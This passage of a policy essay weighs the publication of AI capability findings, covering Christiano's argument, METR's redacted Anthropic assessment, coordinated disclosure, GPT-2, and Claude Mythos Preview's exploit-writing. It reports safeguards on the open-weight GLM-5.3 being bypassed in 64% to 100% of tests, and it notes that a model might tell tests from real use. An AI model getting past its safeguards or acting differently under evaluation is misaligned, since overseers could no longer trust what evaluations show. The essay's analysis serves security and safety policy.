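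In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was restricting Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations, and OpenAI soon offered a restricted cyber model of its own. OpenAI may already have had its model well under way, so the timing does not show that one caused the other. Anthropic's announcement may have affected only when or how OpenAI offered its model.

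### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, defended publication in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, the centre's testing team, which is now the independent non-profit METR. He wanted the team to share its tasks, its results and its detailed impressions of what models could and could not do. He accepted that this might draw more investment into AI but thought it would significantly lower the overall risk.

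His main reason was that people who underestimate a model take too few precautions. A company may decide that its security is good enough, or wrongly assume that a model cannot distinguish a test from real use. Governments also respond to evidence of dangerous abilities. The people advancing AI fastest already know roughly what models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else.

Christiano also doubted that any single disclosure made much difference to progress. He noted that the idea of prompting a model to reason in steps appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release. Similarly, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer had each thought of the chain reaction independently.

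He then questioned whether acceleration was as harmful as it looked. If investors fund the easy improvements today, those improvements will not be available later, when investment surges and AI is more dangerous. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would slow later progress by half a day, and that a day later on would be worth about twice as much as a day now, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and governments would be paying more attention.

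The world loses one day at today's value and later gets back half a day. Each later day counts double, so the gain is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which cancels the loss. More generally, the net effect is the number of days returned, multiplied by the value of a later day relative to today's, minus the one day lost.

| Days returned later | Value of a later day | Net effect, in days at today's value |
|---|---|---|
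| 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | +1 |

Christiano thought anything from 0 to 0.9 days returned was reasonable, a range wide enough to turn a clear loss into a clear gain. He thought a later day might be worth much more than two, especially for policy. The half-day figure was also for improvements to "agents", programs that let a language model carry out a task in steps, which is a favourable case. He thought the figure was well below zero for better or more plentiful computer chips, meaning that a faster start would lead to still faster progress later. By this reasoning, whether a published score does harm depends partly on how the people it excites spend their money.

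Christiano estimated that the total benefit of sharing, including better understanding, was 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. He called this "a wild guess" and said his post was not a complete argument. He was thinking mostly about AI escaping human control, so his ratio leaves out the harm a criminal might do with a published result, which is the main worry about tests of biological or hacking ability.

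Christiano complained that his opponents had mostly not made their case explicitly. One objection he had heard was that progress has momentum, so speeding it up now also speeds it up later. Anthropic has since acted on the worry about rivals by cutting material from an outside assessment, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

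That assessment was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

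Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing material. Anthropic had explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious people or was commercially sensitive, so it would show this information to outside evaluators and let them publish their reasoned conclusions.

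If feasibility were the most valuable secret, Anthropic withheld the wrong information. It let METR announce that AI can roughly double a leading company's pace, the news most likely to make a hesitant rival invest, but withheld the details. The choice makes more sense if rivals already believed the claim and lacked only the method. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found neither main result surprising, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same. But he also reported that the assessment had led many people to expect faster progress. That expectation may not lead to more investment, and a month is too short to see whether competitors invested more because of the assessment.

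The result also bears on Christiano's calculation, in which the recovery of half a day depends on progress becoming harder once the easy improvements are gone. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. If AI keeps making AI research faster, an early gain may compound instead of being offset by slower progress later. Christiano partly anticipated this. He thought that if AI did more of the research, lost time would be harder to recover, but later time would be more valuable because the same systems could work on safety. He expected these two effects to cancel out.

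METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and noted that some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing their contents. The Smyth Report had the same problem. A list of what is missing helps readers judge the conclusions, but competitors can also learn from it which kinds of evidence to gather about their own models.

The cuts made the findings harder to check. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders would need much of the missing evidence to judge that disagreement.

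In response to the published findings, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report on November 27. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, writing that the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". The same day Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason not to publish something did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and that Anthropic's answer reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. Confidential access would address the objection about helping competitors if the committee could keep the report secret, but secrecy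 can fail, as it did at the Manhattan Project even though its main laboratory was hidden in a desert.

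## Software flaws: warning those who can fix the problem

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often keep it secret only until the program's maker has had time to act, because the maker can usually remove it. The Manhattan Project's secrets had no such time limit, because nobody could make a city safe from an atomic bomb by learning how one worked.

### How coordinated disclosure works

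Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, also called "responsible disclosure", means telling a software maker about a flaw first and the public later. It usually runs like this:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and checks that it is real.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the maker and sets a date for publication. The standard deadline is 90 days, according to The Decoder.
3. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a patch, a change to the program that removes it.
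4. The maker releases the patch and users install it.
5. The researcher publishes the details, normally after the patch but sometimes because the deadline has passed.

Publishing the details of a flaw after a fix is released usually favours defenders, because many computers no longer have the flaw by the time attackers read about it. Other programmers can also check their own code for the same mistake.

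The deadline exists because companies used to ignore private reports. *Securing Medical Research*, a 2012 essay for *Science* by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, describes how the practice developed. At first, researchers told companies about flaws privately, and companies often did nothing because their customers didn't know. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, and companies threatened to sue them and called the flaws theoretical. So researchers began publishing everything, sometimes including working attack code, and companies learned to patch quickly. Researchers started giving a month or two of advance notice only after that. Schneier thought that without the threat of full publication, companies would go back to ignoring them.

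### Schneier's advice to virologists

Schneier wrote the essay in response to the argument over the two H5N1 papers, and offered virologists five lessons from computer security:

- Secrecy is a fragile defence, because nobody can take a secret back once it is out.
- Leaving out technical details does little, since news of a result makes it much easier for others to work out the rest.
- Technical difficulty protects only for a time, and what is impossible today will be a doctoral thesis in 20 years.
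- Research data sits on networked computers, which a determined attacker can break into.
- National bans move research abroad, as happened when the US National Security Agency tried to control cryptography research.

These are good reasons to expect secrets to leak, but weaker reasons to publish them. A 20-year delay would help vaccine developers a great deal. If news of a result gives away much of the method, a cautious researcher might also announce nothing. The case for publishing software flaws depends heavily on being able to patch them, and Schneier had no equivalent for a virus. He suggested that virologists might work with vaccine developers to have a vaccine ready when the results came out, but admitted it would not be easy. He also accepted that a weakness in every copy of Windows is less serious than a weakness in every person.

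### GPT-2 and responsible disclosure

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible English, but held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It then released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". "Responsible disclosure" is a term from computer security, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) showed that OpenAI's critics also took their arguments from that field.

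Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code and eventually the full model. They argued that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI, saying such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he said that they did pose dangers and that this was a reason for more openness. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their copy to show that holding it back was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI had waited several.

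The students showed that a small, skilled team could copy the model, but not that every forger could. By publishing their copy, they made it available to forgers who could not have produced one themselves. Gokaslan's comparison also leaves out the purpose of the delay. A software company uses the month to write a patch, but there was no company OpenAI could notify that could stop people from believing fake news.

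### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed conclusions that might not hold in their field. They proposed comparing how much a publication would help people misuse a technology with how much it would help others prevent misuse. Their comparison left out accidents and the wider benefits of open science, so a finding that publication increases misuse would not by itself settle whether to publish.

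Shevlane and Dafoe's framework starts with counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers or defenders would have obtained the knowledge without publication. Attackers might discover it themselves or get it from one another. Researchers often argue that another team will publish soon anyway, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and tell them to ask what decision they would want their whole field to make. A warning helps defenders most when a system has many hidden weaknesses, and least when the danger is already obvious.

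Readers must also be able to apply the knowledge, which depends on whether they understand it, what else they need, and whether knowledge meant for defence also helps with attack. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. Finished code lets less skilled people use a discovery, while a scientific insight mainly helps experts.

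Three more factors determine how much defenders gain. The first is how many additional people would look for a fix. The second is whether an effective fix exists, since some weaknesses are fundamental to a system and some attacks overwhelm any defence. The third is how hard it is to distribute the fix. A website's owner can correct a fault for all users at once, but a faulty lock has to be replaced on every door.

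Most of these points favor disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so attackers may already know about them.

The case for openness is weaker for pathogens that have no vaccine, such as HIV. Locks are also hard to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He knew of no simple and completely effective remedy except replacing the master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The case for openness is weakest in nuclear engineering. Publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan more able to destroy each other's cities without helping either country build better bunkers.

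Shevlane and Dafoe thought many AI misuses would be harder to fix than software flaws because these misuses exploit social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop relying on familiar voices. Detection software also has limits. When the Grover team filtered out the articles its detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect. Screening phone calls could require surveillance. Large companies such as Facebook would probably discover many defensive insights without help from published research.

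Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not measure the factors behind this conclusion, and their main examples were fake text and speech. By 2026, AI models could also find software flaws, which fall under computer security, the field where they thought disclosure worked best.

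### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model produced working attacks on already patched Firefox flaws 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Engineers with no security training had also asked the model for an attack overnight and found a working one in the morning.

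Anthropic applied the logic of coordinated disclosure to both the flaws and the model that found them. It published scores and an outline of its test method, but withheld most of the flaws because over 99% were still unpatched. It did not entirely control the timing of the announcement. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that a draft had leaked in March from files Anthropic had accidentally left public. Schneier had warned virologists of a similar risk with networked computers.

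To make its claims easier to check later, Anthropic published cryptographic commitments to some of the withheld details. It used a standard formula to turn each document into a short string of characters called a hash. Nobody, including attackers, can feasibly reconstruct the document from the hash or write a different document with the same hash. Anthropic promised to release each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. Anyone could then apply the formula and confirm that the document had not changed since April, though the hash itself doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious.

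Ten days after the announcement, Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie objected in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security) that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but it had not reported how often the model identified flaws that did not exist.

Schneier and Lie also objected that a single private company, Anthropic, was deciding whose systems to defend first. Its partners made widely used software, while the makers of medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems had to wait. An attacker who knew one of those fields well might still use such a model to attack it. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but wanted independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academics.

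Anthropic has since published some of the missing figures on its disclosure dashboard. By November 2, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 possible flaws found by its models and confirmed 94.2% of them (Anthropic, 2026). The overall false-alarm rate is still uncertain, because the firms had not reviewed the other 31,590 candidates and Anthropic prioritizes flaws that look serious. Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The objection about who chooses which systems to defend first remains unanswered.

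### When flaws arrive faster than patches

By November 2 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%. That share should rise, since some reports were only days old. It can't be compared directly with the 99% figure from April, which covered every flaw Mythos Preview had found, including those Anthropic had not yet reported.

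Disclosure deadlines work by pressuring companies that could fix a flaw but would rather not. They are much less effective when a volunteer maintains a free program and suddenly receives dozens of valid reports. If the deadline passes before the volunteer can write the patches, publication helps attackers. Larger companies show signs of adapting. In May, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

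Even a patch can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, as Soviet readers compared the two versions of the Smyth Report. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Software makers therefore need to get patches to users quickly.

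### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a model protects people only until attackers get a comparable one. Many will look for an open-weight model, which they can download, modify and run without its developer's supervision. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI compared models on the group's cybersecurity index, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarised the results in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160, above GPT-5.4 from March (157) but below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), both from April. Lee and Barry put open-weight models six to seven months behind, though Mantell and Stewart cautioned that some scores came from only a few tests.

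The UK government's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Epoch AI's scores suggest that GLM-5.3 was nearly as capable as Mythos Preview, but not quite. It didn't have to match Mythos Preview to be dangerous, though, and Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their tests.

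Withholding Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders roughly half a year. In slightly more than that time, maintainers patched about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The delay was useful, but far too short for maintainers to finish the repairs.

It also disadvantaged defenders outside Glasswing. Saxe complained in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that they could not use Anthropic's best model while attackers could download one nearly as good. Z.ai made a similar argument for openness when it announced GLM-5.3, saying that the world needed "an open shield". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards prevented American models from helping. One investigation does not show that defenders gain more than attackers,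 and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used the weights. It delayed their release by two weeks for safety checks, a much shorter wait than OpenAI's for GPT-2.

### A fix that takes years to spread

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic 2026). They told the US government first and consulted it about what to publish and when. They did not name the affected algorithms or reveal their methods, and said that the public faced no immediate threat.

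The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no single company can patch them for everyone. The remedy is to adopt newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and which governments and companies were already introducing to protect against future quantum computers. Banks, governments and websites must each make the change. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline up from several years away to the first half of 2027. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, this case resembles the master-key locks, because an effective fix exists but is expensive to spread.

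The companies had good reason to announce the general finding, because few organisations will rush an expensive change without such a warning. Publishing the methods was less justified, since a bank can adopt the new standards without knowing how to break the old ones. Flu surveillance laboratories, by contrast, needed to know which mutations to look for. Announcing the result while withholding the method is therefore a more promising compromise here than for H5N1.

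Announcing a discovery may still help others repeat it, as Schneier pointed out in 2012. Two companies had already found such software flaws separately, and they warned that American laboratories were not the only ones doing this research.

Outsiders also have less to examine than they did in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that did not affect any system in use. The public has to rely on people with confidential access to assess the December findings. *The Record* reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed, after a US briefing, that the discovery was new and valid.

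### One flaw, one score and one method

Suppose the model in the claw-machine example also finds a flaw in the machine's software that makes the claw grip at full strength when someone presses two buttons together. The developer now has to decide what to publish about the flaw, the headline score and the elicitation method, and each may need a different decision.

| Question | Two-button flaw | Headline score | Elicitation method |
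|---|---|---|---|
| Would cheats learn it anyway? | Some might discover it by accident | Yes, if they try a public chatbot | Probably not, if it was hard to invent |
| Could they use it? | Immediately | Not without a technique | Yes, on similar models |
| Who could work on a fix? | The manufacturer | Fairground owners, manufacturers and AI developers | AI developers and testers |
| Does a fix exist? | Yes, a patch | Partly, such as changing the claw's timing | Partly, such as training models to refuse |
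| How costly is it to spread? | Cheap if the machines update online | Each owner must act | Cheap for online models, but impossible to impose on downloaded ones |

The developer should report the flaw to the manufacturer and publish it after the machines are patched. If a technician has to visit every machine, the manufacturer will need more time.

The score is safer to publish early. Publishing it warns many owners without giving cheats instructions, and no single manufacturer could solve the problem with a patch. Governments have published such results. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open-weight release, performed significantly below the latest leading models. If a score revealed an unexpected ability in an unreleased model, the developer could warn manufacturers and officials before publishing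 the score, as Anthropic did with US officials before it announced Mythos Preview.

Disclosing the elicitation method requires more caution if it took skill to invent, because many cheats could then use a method that few could have found themselves. The developer could share it privately with other developers and testers, who need it to check their own models. Fairground owners can protect themselves without it. Keeping the method secret achieves little if it is as simple as asking the model to think step by step. Anthropic published an outline of its Mythos Preview tests, in which the main instruction was essentially a request to find a flaw.

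Developers can train one model to resist a difficult method, but the method may still work on an older model that people have already downloaded, or on a new one from another company. Because no patch makes the method safe to publish on a particular date, a fixed 90-day deadline would make little sense. The developer would do better to review whether to publish as other people discover the method and the models change.
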